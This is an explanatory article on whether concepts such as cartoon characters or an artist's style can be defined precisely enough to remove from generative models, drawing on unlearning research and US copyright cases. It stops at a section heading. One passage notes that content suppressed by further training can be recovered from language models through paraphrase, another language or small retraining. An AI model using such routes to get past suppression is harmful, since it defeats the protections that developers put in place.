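# Can harmful or protected concepts be specified precisely enough to remove from generative models?

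## What removing a concept from a model means

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. ChatGPT runs on one, as do image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which turn written descriptions into pictures. Developers build these models from huge collections of existing material, much of it from the web, so they can produce things that some people object to, such as paintings in the style of a living artist, a film studio's cartoon character, the face of a private person, nude pictures, or instructions for making a weapon.

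Machine unlearning means removing something unwanted from a trained model without building the model again. Engineers and policymakers have discussed it as a remedy since about 2016, at first with requests to delete records in mind. European data protection law gives people a right to demand that companies delete their personal data, and a record, such as a file, an account or a photograph, has a clear boundary. Developers, courts and regulators now often ask for the removal of a concept, meaning a pattern that a model has learned across many examples, such as "Van Gogh's style" or "Mickey Mouse". Because no file marks where a concept ends, someone has to define its boundary, and it is hard to tell whether anyone can do so precisely enough for an algorithm to act on.

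### Why a model has no rows to delete

Deleting one customer's row from a database leaves the other rows unchanged, but nothing in a generative model corresponds to a row. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) explains what a model is with a toy example. The toy model takes a temperature in New York and returns "above average" or "below average". It contains one number, the average of past readings, which is its parameter. The past readings are its training data, and calculating their average is its training.

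Suppose 1,000 readings average 12.40 degrees, and one of them, a reading of 30 degrees, must be removed. The average doesn't store that reading separately, but arithmetic can undo its effect. Subtracting 30 from the total of 12,400 and dividing by 999 gives a new average of 12.38, exactly what it would have been without the reading. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) recounts that Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang, who coined the term "unlearning" in 2015, took a similar approach by rewriting learning algorithms as sums.

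Modern generative models are neural networks, and a training example's effect on them can't be removed by subtracting it from a sum. A network has millions or billions of parameters, which start as random numbers. The training algorithm takes a small batch of examples (for an image generator, pictures with captions), compares the model's output with the correct output for those examples, and shifts the parameters slightly to make the correct output more likely. It then repeats this with the next batch. Each shift starts where the previous one ended, so a picture in the first batch has some effect on every later step.

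After training, a model computes a picture from its parameters and the user's prompt (a text description of what the user wants), without looking anything up in the training data. Cooper and colleagues therefore warn against thinking of the result as a collage of pieces cut from particular pictures. The model has generalised, meaning that it performs well on inputs that were not in its training data. Generalisation is most of what makes these models useful, but it also makes it hard to remove things from them.

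If the request is instead to remove "the heatwave" from the toy model's average, the subtraction is just as easy, but someone must first decide which days were the heatwave.

### Removal and suppression

The word "remove" covers two tasks, which *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls removal and suppression.

Removal, in the strict sense, means producing a model as if its developer had never trained it on certain data. The sure way to do this is to delete that data from the dataset and train a new model from scratch. Researchers often call this the "gold standard", but for a large model it is usually too expensive to do on request. Some cheaper methods organise the training in advance so that a later deletion requires repeating only part of it, but they don't help if the model has already been trained without them. Others adjust the trained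 model's parameters and come with a proof that the result is close to a retrained model.

"Close" has an exact meaning here. Call the training data D and the examples that must go the forget set, F. Training involves chance (the order of the examples, for instance), so two runs on the same data end with different parameters, and the only fair comparison is between the probabilities of ending up with one sort of model or another. A method meets the usual definition if, for every set R of possible models,

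Pr[edited model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in R] + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. The retrained model is one trained on D without F. If ε and δ are both zero, the edited model and the retrained one are statistically identical, and small values allow a small gap. The standard is always the retrained model, whatever that model turns out to produce.

Suppression means making a model, or the system around it, less likely to output certain content, regardless of what the model still contains. A developer can train the model further to avoid the content, or leave the model unchanged and put a filter between it and the user. Most of what researchers now publish as unlearning for generative models is suppression, and Bogen and colleagues doubt that it should be called unlearning.

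Suppressing a concept in a model's outputs does not remove it from the model. A filter leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Further training does change them, but *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) reports that researchers have recovered content that such training was meant to remove from language models, using a paraphrase, a question in another language or a little extra training. A filter that blocks Spiderman also has to recognise him, so the system as a whole keeps information about him even if the model inside it has none. Suppression is enough when the user only needs never to see the concept, but it does not resolve the complaint of a person who never agreed to the use of their data, because that complaint is the same whether or not the data ever appears in an output.

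Removing information from a model's training data does not guarantee suppression, meaning that the information stays out of the model's outputs. A model trained without a particular phone number can still produce it if the training data contained many other phone numbers. The best-known demonstration of this problem involves a cartoon mouse.

### Mickey Mouse in the holiday photographs

Aaron Gokaslan and colleagues built CommonCanvas, a family of image generators, to test whether a developer could do without unlicensed pictures. They collected roughly 70 million images under Creative Commons licences, which are standard public licences that let other people reuse a work. The images lacked the captions that training requires, so the team generated synthetic ones. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that the collection was less than 3% of the size of LAION, the web collection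 the team compared it with, but that the largest CommonCanvas model performed about as well as Stable Diffusion 2 when people judged the pictures.

CommonCanvas's training data contains no unlicensed, in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse. The model therefore already meets the gold standard described above for removing him, since a developer who deleted all such pictures from a training set and retrained would get a model like this one. Yet when Bogen and colleagues gave it the prompt "Mickey Mouse", it produced a picture that resembles him closely enough, in their view, that a court could find it too similar to Disney's character.

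The explanation is that people photograph Mickey Mouse on holiday at Disney World and put the pictures online under a Creative Commons licence. Each photographer can license the photograph but not the character in it. The synthetic captions may have helped. A model can learn from a photograph what "Mickey Mouse" looks like only if those words accompany it, and a captioning program that already recognised him could have supplied them.

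A single picture proves that this can happen, but not how often. It has happened with more than one character. When Alkhatib and colleagues prompted one of the CommonCanvas models for SpongeBob SquarePants, in one case using only his name, the model generated him.

Researchers disagree about what follows from this. Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that the retrained model is the wrong standard. If a model with clean training data still draws SpongeBob, then under the formula above there is "nothing to unlearn", yet SpongeBob's owner has the same complaint as before. They would instead define success by how often the model gives acceptable outputs. It must do so at least a stated share of the time on material it should keep, and fail to do so at least another stated share of the time on material it should forget. Yoon and colleagues see no failure in the SpongeBob case. They argue that if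 the information is also in data the developer may use, a retrained model should be able to use it. Anyone who wants the information suppressed regardless is, in their view, asking for a policy about outputs, which needs a different name and test.

The two sides mostly agree about the facts. For someone who wants a character removed, the output standard is clearly closer to the goal. But as Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge, it requires a grading function, a rule that scores each output as acceptable or not. For "no pictures of SpongeBob", that rule is a definition of SpongeBob. Drawing that boundary is no easier for outputs than for training data.

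### How much of the world is Spiderman?

The CommonCanvas team could also delete the holiday photographs, but it would be hard to know where to stop. Bogen and colleagues work through this problem using Spiderman as an example.

Suppose a developer deletes every in-copyright image of Spiderman that it can find. The dataset still contains images of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes, and a model can assemble the character from them, much as CommonCanvas did with Mickey. The target, meaning the requester's written description of what to remove, was under-inclusive because it missed some of what was meant to go. The developer then widens the target to include comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. This might well remove Spiderman, but the target is now over-inclusive because it also covers an enormous amount of material that nobody objected to.

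There may be a sensible place to stop removing data somewhere between the costumes and the colour blue, but neither the dataset nor the algorithm determines it. Bogen and colleagues call the choice difficult, "if not arbitrary". This also undermines the use of a retrained model as the gold standard. A researcher who compares a method that needs less compute against a model retrained "without Spiderman" first has to decide whether the retraining should exclude only the comics or the costumes too.

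Suppressing a concept is also difficult, because a filter strict enough to catch every image of Spiderman is likely to block other superheroes with similar colours and parodies that the law allows.

### Untraining and unlearning

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) name two requests that researchers had been conflating. Untraining undoes the effect of listed examples, while unlearning undoes the effect of everything those examples represent.

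An example with shapes illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. A model classifies a collection of shapes correctly, and the forget set consists of two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still gets the two circles right, because the collection has plenty of other circles to learn from, but it gets the star wrong, because other stars are scarce. After perfect unlearning of "being a circle or a star", the model gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set.

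Untraining an example can mean leaving the model almost unchanged. Researchers measure how much a model depends on an example by how much more likely it is to get that example right when trained with it than when trained without it. If those probabilities are 97% and 96%, the example made almost no difference, and untraining it correctly leaves the model nearly as it was. This is probably true of one copy of a much-reproduced painting. If the copy's owner asked for it to be removed, the developer could comply fully without visibly changing the pictures the model generates.

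Let S be the listed examples and S_full the complete set of examples of the concept in the training data D. Untraining aims to produce the model that would result from training on D without S, so a developer needs only the list. Unlearning aims to produce the model that would result from training on D without S_full, so it requires a definition of the concept to determine what belongs in S_full. Triantafillou and colleagues note that a partial list does not identify a single concept. Ten of Van Gogh's sunflower paintings could stand for his sunflowers, his whole style, Post-Impressionism or flowers in general, and each reading gives a different S_full and therefore a different target model.

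The difference between S and S_full matters in practice. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments with corrupted training data by Goel and colleagues (2024). Methods that worked when the forget set contained all the corrupted examples failed catastrophically when it contained only some.

Finding all of S_full is hard even when the concept is broad and familiar. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes an attempt to train an image generator on data containing no art. The researchers started with a collection of photographs and removed those whose captions contained art-related words, then those that a matching program scored as close to art-related terms. Filtering reduced the number of images containing artwork from 315 in 10,000 to 72 in 10,000, so nearly a quarter of the art got through. At that rate, a million photographs would still include about 7,200 with art. The filters missed some of these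 images outright, but the count also depends on the definition of art. The researchers counted tapestries, logos and sculptures in the background, and someone who doesn't consider a logo art would have got different numbers from the same photographs.

Triantafillou and colleagues say their scheme applies only where the concept comes from a well-defined part of the training data. An ability such as detecting the edges of objects may come from many different pictures, leaving no natural subset to remove.

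Researchers don't agree on what "unlearning" means. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word for removing precisely listed data, which Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining." Bogen and colleagues report that it is used loosely for both removal and suppression. So a company that says its model has "unlearned" an artist may have deleted some files, tried to remove a style, or installed a filter.

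### Boundaries from the law

People who want a concept removed from a model often use the law to define its boundary. Copyright gives the creator of an original work exclusive control, for a limited time, over copying it and making new works based on it. Under the U.S. Code's *17 U.S.C. §102. Subject matter of copyright* (1990), copyright covers works "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", including pictures and films, but never ideas or concepts.

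That exclusion is known as the idea/expression line. Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea but not the idea itself. The Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression (17 U.S.C. § 102(b))*, which federal judges in the western United States can use to explain the rule to a jury, adds that facts are also free to use, such as the names and addresses in a telephone directory. Disney's particular mouse is an expression of the idea of a cheerful cartoon mouse. Courts have had to argue about whether an artist's style is idea or expression.

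Substantial similarity is the degree of likeness in protected expression that makes a copy an infringement under US law. The common tests for it are subjective, and Bogen and colleagues stress that a program can't use any measure of similarity to determine which pictures would meet them. Whether copying a colour scheme is a problem, for example, may depend on which work it comes from.

The right of publicity, which in the United States comes mostly from state law, lets people control the commercial use of their name, face, voice and other identifying features. It protects a person's identity rather than a particular work, so owning the copyright in a portrait does not give a photographer the right to use the sitter's face to sell things.

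Legislators and judges made these rules for people who argue about one case at a time with the facts in front of them. Cooper and colleagues observe that machine-learning engineers instead need a measure that uses features fixed in advance and applies to every output, or nearly every one.

### Four ways a definition can fail

A definition is vague if it has borderline cases, outputs on which informed people applying the same definition disagree. Step-by-step instructions for a bomb clearly count as help with making one and a school chemistry syllabus clearly does not, but people will disagree about some outputs in between.

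A definition is ambiguous when it has several meanings, even if each is clear by itself. "Forget Stephen King", an example from Yoon and colleagues, could mean forgetting the facts of the novelist's life, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations.

A definition depends on context if it covers an output in one use but not in another. For example, a picture of Spiderman may be lawful in a parody but infringing when printed on a T-shirt.

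A definition can also change over time. The version of Mickey Mouse in the 1928 film *Steamboat Willie* entered the US public domain at the start of 2024, while later versions stayed protected. A list of protected Mickey Mouse pictures that was accurate in December 2023 was therefore out of date within weeks.

These failures need different fixes. Ambiguity is the easiest to resolve, since somebody can ask the requester which meaning they intended and write it down. Vagueness is harder because a longer definition only moves the boundary, and if a cut-off is set to settle the borderline cases, people who disagreed about those pictures will then disagree about the cut-off. When a concept depends on context, better wording does not help a filter that receives only the image. The filter would need to know what the user plans to do with the image, and Bogen and colleagues note that generative systems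 typically do not have that information. If a concept changes over time, its definition needs a date and someone responsible for revising it.

### Define, instruct, test, commit

Removing a concept from a model takes four steps, and their order matters. The first is to define the target clearly enough that two people looking at the same picture can usually agree whether it counts. Second, an engineer turns that definition into something an algorithm can use, such as a forget set, a filter rule or a phrase in an erasure formula, because an algorithm cannot read "Van Gogh's style" as a critic would. Third, somebody tests whether the concept is gone, usually with a detector, a program that decides whether an output contains the target. Finally, a company, a legislature or a court commits to the result in a policy, a law or an order that other people can enforce.

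Different people tend to do these jobs, and each can use their own definition without stating it. Suppose a judge orders a developer to remove Mickey Mouse from its model. The developer's engineer deletes every unlicensed picture of him and retrains. An auditor then prompts the model with his name and checks the output. With a model like CommonCanvas, the engineer would report success and the auditor would report failure, and both would be right about what they checked. Whether the training data or the output was the right thing to check depends on the wording of the order.

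## Defining an artist's style

Removing an artist's style from a model requires defining that style, but often the artist can offer only a name and some examples. In late 2022 a Reddit user further trained Stable Diffusion on 32 pictures by Hollie Mengert, an illustrator who works in animation, so that anybody could make new pictures that looked like hers. In *Elements of Style*, the copyright scholar Benjamin Sobel (2024) compared the model's pictures with Mengert's and saw a meaningful resemblance, but admitted that he could hardly explain it beyond saying that they just look alike. Mengert herself recognised brush textures and some colours but did not see herself in the characters, and she said the model wasn't really mimicking her style.

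Sobel and Mengert disagree about the same pictures, although Mengert drew the originals. Their disagreement suggests that the pictures are borderline cases and that "Mengert's style" is a vague target, so an engineer would need a more exact specification than her name.

### A genre, a manner or a single picture

Sobel notes that "style" in its broadest sense means a genre, such as pointillism in painting. More narrowly, it means the features that mark a picture as part of one artist's body of work. It can also mean the features of a single picture, or of part of one.

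How broadly a style is defined also affects other painters. Removing Post-Impressionism to remove Van Gogh would also remove Gauguin and Cézanne. If only the features of *The Starry Night* were removed, the model could still paint wheat fields in the same thick swirls. Artists who ask for removal nearly always mean their personal style, which is harder to describe than a movement or a single work.

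Sobel defines an artist's style as the cumulative effect of many separate expressive choices. Using watercolour may be part of a style, but it isn't a style by itself. Piet Mondrian's mature paintings are among the easiest to describe. An encyclopedia entry that Sobel quotes lists straight lines, right angles, primary colours, and black, white and grey, but the flag of Norway also fits that description. An art historian adds that Mondrian's shapes seldom touch the edges of the canvas, and that a dense background holds them taut, which gives the pictures a staccato rhythm. This rules out the flag, but the reader now has to judge what counts as a staccato rhythm.

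A list of a style's elements will usually have this problem. Nobody owns right angles, and many other pictures have them. People recognise a Mondrian by the combination of elements, and Sobel warns that a lawyer who separates them is likely to end up with "a pile of unprotectable ideas and techniques". But people can recognise a style without such a list. A museum visitor can see that Leonardo and Seurat painted differently without knowing the word "pointillism".

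In US copyright cases, the test for substantial similarity that the Ninth Circuit set out in 1977 requires both specific shared features and an overall resemblance. Experts may first break the two works into features and compare them one by one. The jury then decides whether an ordinary person would find the works similar, without breaking them into features. Two pictures in the same style can easily look alike to a jury while sharing few features that an expert could list.

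Image generators make an artist's style harder to define, because they are good at reproducing similarities that people can see but can't describe. In Sobel's example, a user asks for a princess in an airport and adds "holliemengert artstyle". The user names the style but doesn't describe it, so the model supplies it from what it learned in training. The model therefore contains something that works like a definition of the artist Hollie Mengert's style, but in numbers that neither she nor a judge can interpret.

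### Technique or expression?

American judges usually handle claims about style by asking which side of the idea/expression line it falls on. They have put it on both.

The view that anyone may use a style goes back to *Baker v. Selden* (1879), in which the Supreme Court held that the copyright in a book on bookkeeping did not cover the bookkeeping method itself. The justices used drawing as one example, reasoning that copyright covers a book on perspective but not the way of drawing it teaches, even if nobody had drawn that way before. They treated pictures made to give pleasure differently, allowing an artist to own the pictures but not the technique behind them.

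Later judges applied the same reasoning to art. In *Dave Grossman Designs v. Bortin* (1972), a dispute over statues of children, the court explained that Picasso could hold copyright in his Cubist portrait of three women, but that other artists could also paint three women in a Cubist manner. *Hayuk v. Starbucks* (2016) is closer to artists' current complaints about image generators. Hayuk, who paints overlapping rays in bright colours, alleged that Starbucks's advertisements had taken the "core" of her work, though not that they had closely copied any one painting. The court dismissed the claim because it considered this core a set of concepts or methods that nobody could monopolise.

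In 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria took the same position in an AI case, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*. A group of authors had objected that Meta's language model, Llama, would mimic their writing styles if a user asked. Chhabria answered that copyright protects expression, not style.

The best-known ruling on the other side is *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987). Saul Steinberg's cover for *The New Yorker* shows Manhattan large in the foreground and the rest of the world tiny beyond the Hudson River. Columbia's poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* looked across Manhattan in the opposite direction, with three of the film's characters in front and landmarks that Steinberg had not drawn. The judge ruled for Steinberg without a trial, citing the sketchy drawing, spiky lettering, narrow blue wash for the sky and red band along the horizon. He called style "one ingredient" of expression.

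Some of the rulings that support Steinberg's position concern much plainer material. In *Chuck Blore & Don Richman v. 20/20 Advertising* (1987), two firms made television commercials with the same actress. The court treated montage, camera angle, framing, jewellery and make-up as expression, and considered only the general idea of a celebrity praising a product free for anyone to use.

In *Copyrighting Style* (2025), Buccafusco reviewed federal opinions on whether copyright protects style and found them about evenly split. He admits that the count is rough, since there is no clear way to weigh a Supreme Court opinion against district court opinions. Judges disagreed within a single case in 2018, when the Ninth Circuit upheld a verdict that the song "Blurred Lines" infringed one by Marvin Gaye. The majority wrote that its decision did not allow anyone to own a musical style, but the dissenting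 judge wrote that it did.

Sobel suspects that judges often decide whether to protect a feature of a picture first, then call it "expression" if they protect it and "style" if they don't. He therefore calls the slogan "you can't copyright style" close to meaningless. His claim is only about what courts do, and he says there are strong arguments for narrower protection.

More rulings may not settle the matter. In a 1930 case about how much of a play's plot its author could own, Judge Learned Hand wrote of the line between idea and expression that "nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can". Hand still thought a boundary existed. Judge Lewis Kaplan went further in *Mannion v. Coors Brewing* (2005), a case about two photographs of a man in a white T-shirt and jewellery. He concluded that the line has no meaning for visual art, because an artist's idea is to show a particular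 subject in a particular way. If he is right, engineers can't use this part of the law to define the boundary of a style.

### Bodies of work and famous names

Buccafusco thinks style is both idea and expression, but he also finds two mistakes in rulings that protect it.

One mistake is to protect an artist's body of work as a whole, because the US statute gives copyright to each work separately. Buccafusco imagines six paintings by six artists, each protected against close copies. If one artist had painted all six, each painting should get the same protection as before. But an artist who can claim their shared style also gains control over pictures that resemble the six without closely copying any of them, including pictures that nobody has painted yet. He sees this happening in *Dr. Seuss v. ComicMix* (2020), about a book that put *Star Trek* characters into landscapes like those of *Oh,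 the Places You'll Go!*. The judges also drew on *How the Grinch Stole Christmas!* and *The Sneetches* to describe the plaintiff's work, although each has its own copyright.

Treating a style as property also makes it unclear who owns it. In *Franklin Mint v. National Wildlife Art Exchange* (1978), a painter had sold the copyright in his picture of a cardinal (the bird) and later painted a very similar picture. If his way of painting cardinals were property, either he or the buyer might own it. The court found that he had not infringed the copyright he sold, but it did not decide who would own the style.

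The other mistake is to give famous artists more protection. The judges in the Steinberg and Seuss cases stressed how recognisable the artists' work was, something they could hardly have said of an unknown artist's work. Yet when the photographer Lynn Goldsmith sued over Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince, which he had based on her photograph, the Second Circuit held that Warhol's recognisable style gave him no extra freedom to copy. Buccafusco argues that fame therefore shouldn't widen a plaintiff's rights either.

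A request to "remove Van Gogh's style" names a person instead of a work, and it relies on people recognising his style. On Buccafusco's account, this asks for more than copyright should give. The request can still be reasonable, because a company may suppress whatever it likes. Later sections cover company rules on living artists.

Sobel thinks the rule of comparing one work with one work is weaker than it looks. When a publisher sold a book of 643 trivia questions drawn from 84 episodes of *Seinfeld*, the Second Circuit counted the copying from all the episodes together. Courts also let owners of fictional characters rely on several works at once. When Sobel wrote, no binding appeals court opinion had upheld a ruling that refused to consider a visual artist's style across several works.

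Sobel also shows that infringement can depend on how an artist's works were published. Suppose a painter has made 500 oil paintings in an original style and sold them one by one. A user asks an image generator for a portrait in her style, and the result isn't substantially similar to any single canvas, so it doesn't infringe. Now suppose she had instead first published all 500 in one book, and the user asks for page 501 and gets the same picture. The relevant work is now arguably the whole book, and a jury could find the picture substantially similar to it. The example shows that the one-work rule can give arbitrary results. It is weaker evidence that courts would protect her style, because Sobel assumes that the picture has enough in common with the book.

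### Requiring both the manner and the subject

Buccafusco's solution comes from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman argued in a 1975 essay that style is sometimes a matter of what an artist says, though people commonly call that the subject and define style as how the artist says it. On this view, two biographers differ in style if one writes about public careers and the other about private lives, even if their prose is the same. The Dutch painters Vermeer, de Heem and van der Heyden chose different subjects to express the domestic life of their century, and Goodman counted each painter's choice as part of his style.

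Buccafusco concludes from this that a copyrighted work is a combination of manner and subject, and that copyright should protect only the combination. A new picture would infringe only if it were substantially similar to a particular earlier work in both. He finds support in the Ninth Circuit's 1977 case about McDonald's advertising characters, in which the judges discussed a cheap plaster statue of a nude. On his reading, a statue of a horse might share the plaster statue's manner and a painting of a nude would share its subject, but neither would infringe.

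He applies the test to two invented painters. Leo spends many hours studying how Frida, an established artist, paints shadows, trees and sunset light on a field of grain. He then paints his hometown in Oregon, which she has never seen. If Frida sues, she first has to choose one of her paintings, because a style is not a work. Suppose she chooses a field of grain at sunset. The court compares line, colour and light, and finds them similar, since Leo set out to copy them. It then compares the subjects, and Leo wins because a grain field and an Oregon town are different. The result would be the same if he had instead typed a request into an image generator trained on Frida's paintings and sold the print. If Frida had once painted the same town, the outcome would depend on how closely he had matched her style.

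The answers would be similar for real artists. Buccafusco would allow "Snoop Dogg in the style of Jean-Michel Basquiat" because, as far as anyone knows, Basquiat never painted Snoop Dogg. But Basquiat did paint his friend Fab 5 Freddy, so a court would have to compare a generated portrait of Freddy with that painting.

This proposal is not current law, but it would make a removal order easier to write. The order would list particular paintings, with the subject and manner of each, and tell the developer to keep the model from reproducing those combinations. Two people can usually agree on whether a picture shows Fab 5 Freddy. But the model could still paint any other subject in Frida's manner, such as a town, and an artist who lives on commissions is likely to worry about those new pictures.

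The test also depends on how a court describes the subject. Leo's work can be described as an Oregon town, which Frida never painted, or as a country scene in evening light, which she did. Buccafusco says Steinberg would still win because the film poster shows substantially the same view of New York. But the poster faces the other way and has different landmarks, so the views match only if the description is fairly broad. In the McDonald's case, he chooses a narrow description. The company had admitted copying the idea of a fantasyland full of odd characters, but he would compare a giant lizard with a man who has a cheeseburger for a head, and find no infringement. He grants that the test will sometimes require drawing difficult lines. It moves the vagueness from the manner to the subject, where there is probably less of it but still enough to affect who wins.

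Sobel had already objected to this kind of reasoning. He argues that a generated princess in an airport could infringe even though Mengert has never drawn an airport. The airport is only the easiest part of the picture to name. Mengert's name in the prompt adds countless details that are harder to name, and copyright can protect an original combination of details even when it protects none of them separately. Buccafusco answers that an artist who has painted one subject in a certain way shouldn't control every other subject painted that way. They disagree about how much an artist should own, which a better definition of style wouldn't settle.

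Abstract art causes a different problem, because a painting by Jackson Pollock, for example, has no subject that anyone can easily state. Buccafusco therefore drops that half of the test and compares only the formal features. An abstract painter would then have to prove less than a landscape painter, who must show that the defendant copied both subject and formal features. For an artist like Hayuk, the court would again be comparing coloured rays.

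Many artists asked the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, for protection against AI imitations of their styles. In its July 2024 report on digital replicas, the Office advised against including style in new federal legislation at that time. It also noted that training a model on an artist's own works to imitate them might in some situations support an infringement claim.

### Recognising an artist by computer

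Computer scientists have tried to identify artists' styles without describing them. If a program can reliably identify who made a painting, that artist's paintings must share something distinctive, even if no one can say what it is. Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024) used this idea to build a tool called ArtSavant, presented in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They collected about 91,000 paintings by 372 artists from the website WikiArt, with at least 100 works by each artist.

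One half of the tool, DeepMatch, is a classifier that sorts paintings by artist. It uses CLIP, an existing model that turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to a picture and a phrase that fits it. The researchers trained a small network on 80% of the paintings to predict the artist from a painting's numbers. On the remaining 20%, it named the right artist for 72.8% of individual paintings.

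DeepMatch then takes a vote, assigning a set of pictures to an artist only if at least half of them are individually classified as that artist's. Otherwise it may give no answer. If an artist has 20 test paintings and the classifier has an independent 72.8% chance of getting each one right, the artist passes the vote about 99% of the time. In practice DeepMatch recognised 89.3% of the artists, so the chances clearly aren't equal for everyone. The roughly 40 artists it missed tend to paint very much like someone else. One was Palma il Giovane, whose pictures differ only slightly from those of other Italian Renaissance painters.

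By this measure, whether an artist has a style depends on who else is in the collection. If the researchers added a close imitator of Monet, Monet's work might become harder to recognise, even though his paintings hadn't changed. An engineer who used the classifier to define the style to remove would therefore also have to specify the other artists in the collection.

DeepMatch doesn't show why it matches works to an artist, so the researchers added a second method, TagMatch, that describes style in words. It uses CLIP to label each painting from a vocabulary of 260 terms, covering 16 aspects of art such as colour, medium and brushwork. It then looks for combinations of labels that appear in at least three of an artist's works and that few other artists share. About 40% of the artists use "simple colors", for example, but only 15% combine them with an impressionist style. TagMatch ranked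 the right artist first for 61.6% of the 372 artists, and in the top five for 82.5%.

These word lists don't work as the written definition that a court would want. In the collection, only the French painter Gustave Loiseau had the combination "landscape, simple colors, impressionistic", but a person who read those words would probably think of Monet first. The words single out Loiseau only when CLIP applies the labels, using the cut-off that the researchers chose.

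People don't apply the labels consistently either. Moayeri and colleagues showed each of 1,000 labelled images to three people and asked whether the label fitted. A majority rejected the label for only 17% of the images, but all three people gave the same answer for just 51%. As a rough estimate, if three people agreed at that rate on each of Loiseau's three labels, and each agreement were independent, they would agree on all three labels about 13% of the time. Disagreement therefore grows quickly when a definition has several parts.

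### How many styles had the models learned?

The researchers then tested three image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and OpenJourney. They prompted each with the title of a real painting and the artist's name, such as "the water lillies by Claude Monet", and ran DeepMatch on the results. On average, DeepMatch matched the generated pictures to the intended artist for 20.2% of the artists, or about 75 of the 372. Moayeri and colleagues concluded that only about a fifth of these artists were at high risk of having their styles copied through simple prompts.

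That figure depends heavily on the vote, because an artist whose name produced recognisable pictures 45% of the time would count as not copied. DeepMatch picked the intended artist for 25.9% of individual pictures, averaged across artists, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 372 artists. So the models had learned something about many more artists than were counted as copied. About a quarter of the artists had fewer than 5% of their pictures matched, while 16 had at least 75%. Those 16 included Van Gogh, Monet and Renoir, but also Cindy Sherman and Jacek Yerka, who were both alive and could lose work to imitations.

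The choice of prompts could have raised or lowered the 20% figure. A title such as "the water lillies" gives the model a subject as well as a style, so the classifier may partly be recognising the lilies. But the study covered only simple prompts, so it would have missed cases like that of Mengert, whose imitator trained a model on her pictures. Both versions of Stable Diffusion date from 2022, and Moayeri and colleagues expected that copying might become more common as models improved, so the 20% is best read as a historical result about those models.

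The researchers asked a model for 1,500 of Van Gogh's works by title and scored how similar each result was to the original. The great majority scored below 0.75, far from a duplicate, but elements of his style kept appearing. A search for copies of individual paintings would have missed most of this resemblance, which is why the researchers worked with sets of pictures.

Copyright law compares a new picture with a particular work, while the DeepMatch classifier compares a set of new pictures with an artist's whole output. Leo's painting of Oregon would pass Buccafusco's test, but a good classifier should attribute it to Frida. Conversely, if Frida once made an untypical charcoal sketch and a model copied it line for line, the copy could infringe, but the classifier might not attribute it to her.

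Moayeri and colleagues know that copyright doesn't currently protect an artist's style as such. They offer the tool as evidence that styles exist and are distinctive, which they regard as a precondition for protecting them. But the tool detects something very close to the "core" that Hayuk asked a court to recognise and that the court refused to protect. A developer could use such a classifier to define "Mengert's style" for an engineer, and the definition would at least produce the same result every time, but it wouldn't establish whether Mengert had a right to have those pictures removed.

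### Two lawsuits over style

American courts now have two cases in which the distinction could matter. Sarah Andersen and other visual artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway in the first copyright class action against makers of image generators. In their original complaint, filed in January 2023, the artists conceded that no output was likely to closely match any specific image in the training data, which is awkward under a rule that compares one work with another. Judge William Orrick largely dismissed the complaint that October, as he recounts in a later order in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, and the artists filed a new one.

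The new complaint had more success, and in August 2024 Orrick allowed its main copyright claims to go ahead. According to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024), one point in the artists' favour was that typing their names into Runway's products produced pictures that mimicked their work. But a judge at that stage decides only whether a claim is plausible. The artists argue that the model is itself an infringing copy because it contains their works in some form. Orrick left that question for a later stage, according to the law journal NYU JIPEL. The imitations could help to show what the model contains, even if the artists don't own their styles.

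The artists also accused Midjourney of imitating their trade dress, the distinctive look by which buyers recognise a product's source. Trade dress law may suit a style better than copyright does, since many products can share a look.

A decision on the copyright questions is some way off. The court had planned to hear summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, in November 2026, but moved the hearing to February 17, 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersens copyright lawsuit the 1st filed v AI companies gets pushed* (2026). In September 2026, Judge Orrick postponed it again, to September 29, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

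The other case concerns a much plainer style. EVOX Productions, which photographs cars, sued Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face in July 2026 over about 104,000 of its pictures, which it says were used to train Stable Diffusion. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), Stability responded in October that training on the photographs was fair use, which is copying the law permits without a licence. It also argued that EVOX, in its complaint about the outputs, is trying to own a photographic "look" consisting of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. The court has scheduled a hearing for January 11, 2027 and has not yet ruled.

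Earlier cases give each side some support. In *Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018), about a photograph of Michael Jordan leaping towards a basket, the Ninth Circuit held that a photographer can own an original combination of pose, lighting and camera angle, though not any of those elements separately. It still ruled for Nike because Nike's photographer had made different choices. In the case of the painted cardinals, the court gave realistic pictures only weak protection, reasoning that accuracy leaves an artist little freedom. Stability could argue the same about pictures of cars. Sobel thinks this reasoning confuses realism with reality, since no living cardinal is flat, motionless and shadowless on a pure white background. A studio photograph of a car also differs from the car itself.

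EVOX might do better than Frida under Buccafusco's test. Frida had never painted Leo's town, but EVOX may well have photographed the car model that a user asks for. The subject would then match, and the dispute would be about the manner. However, an order to remove that manner from a generative model, defined as white backgrounds, a certain camera height and a certain kind of lighting, would also cover many other companies' product photos.

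## Defining a fictional character or a protected work

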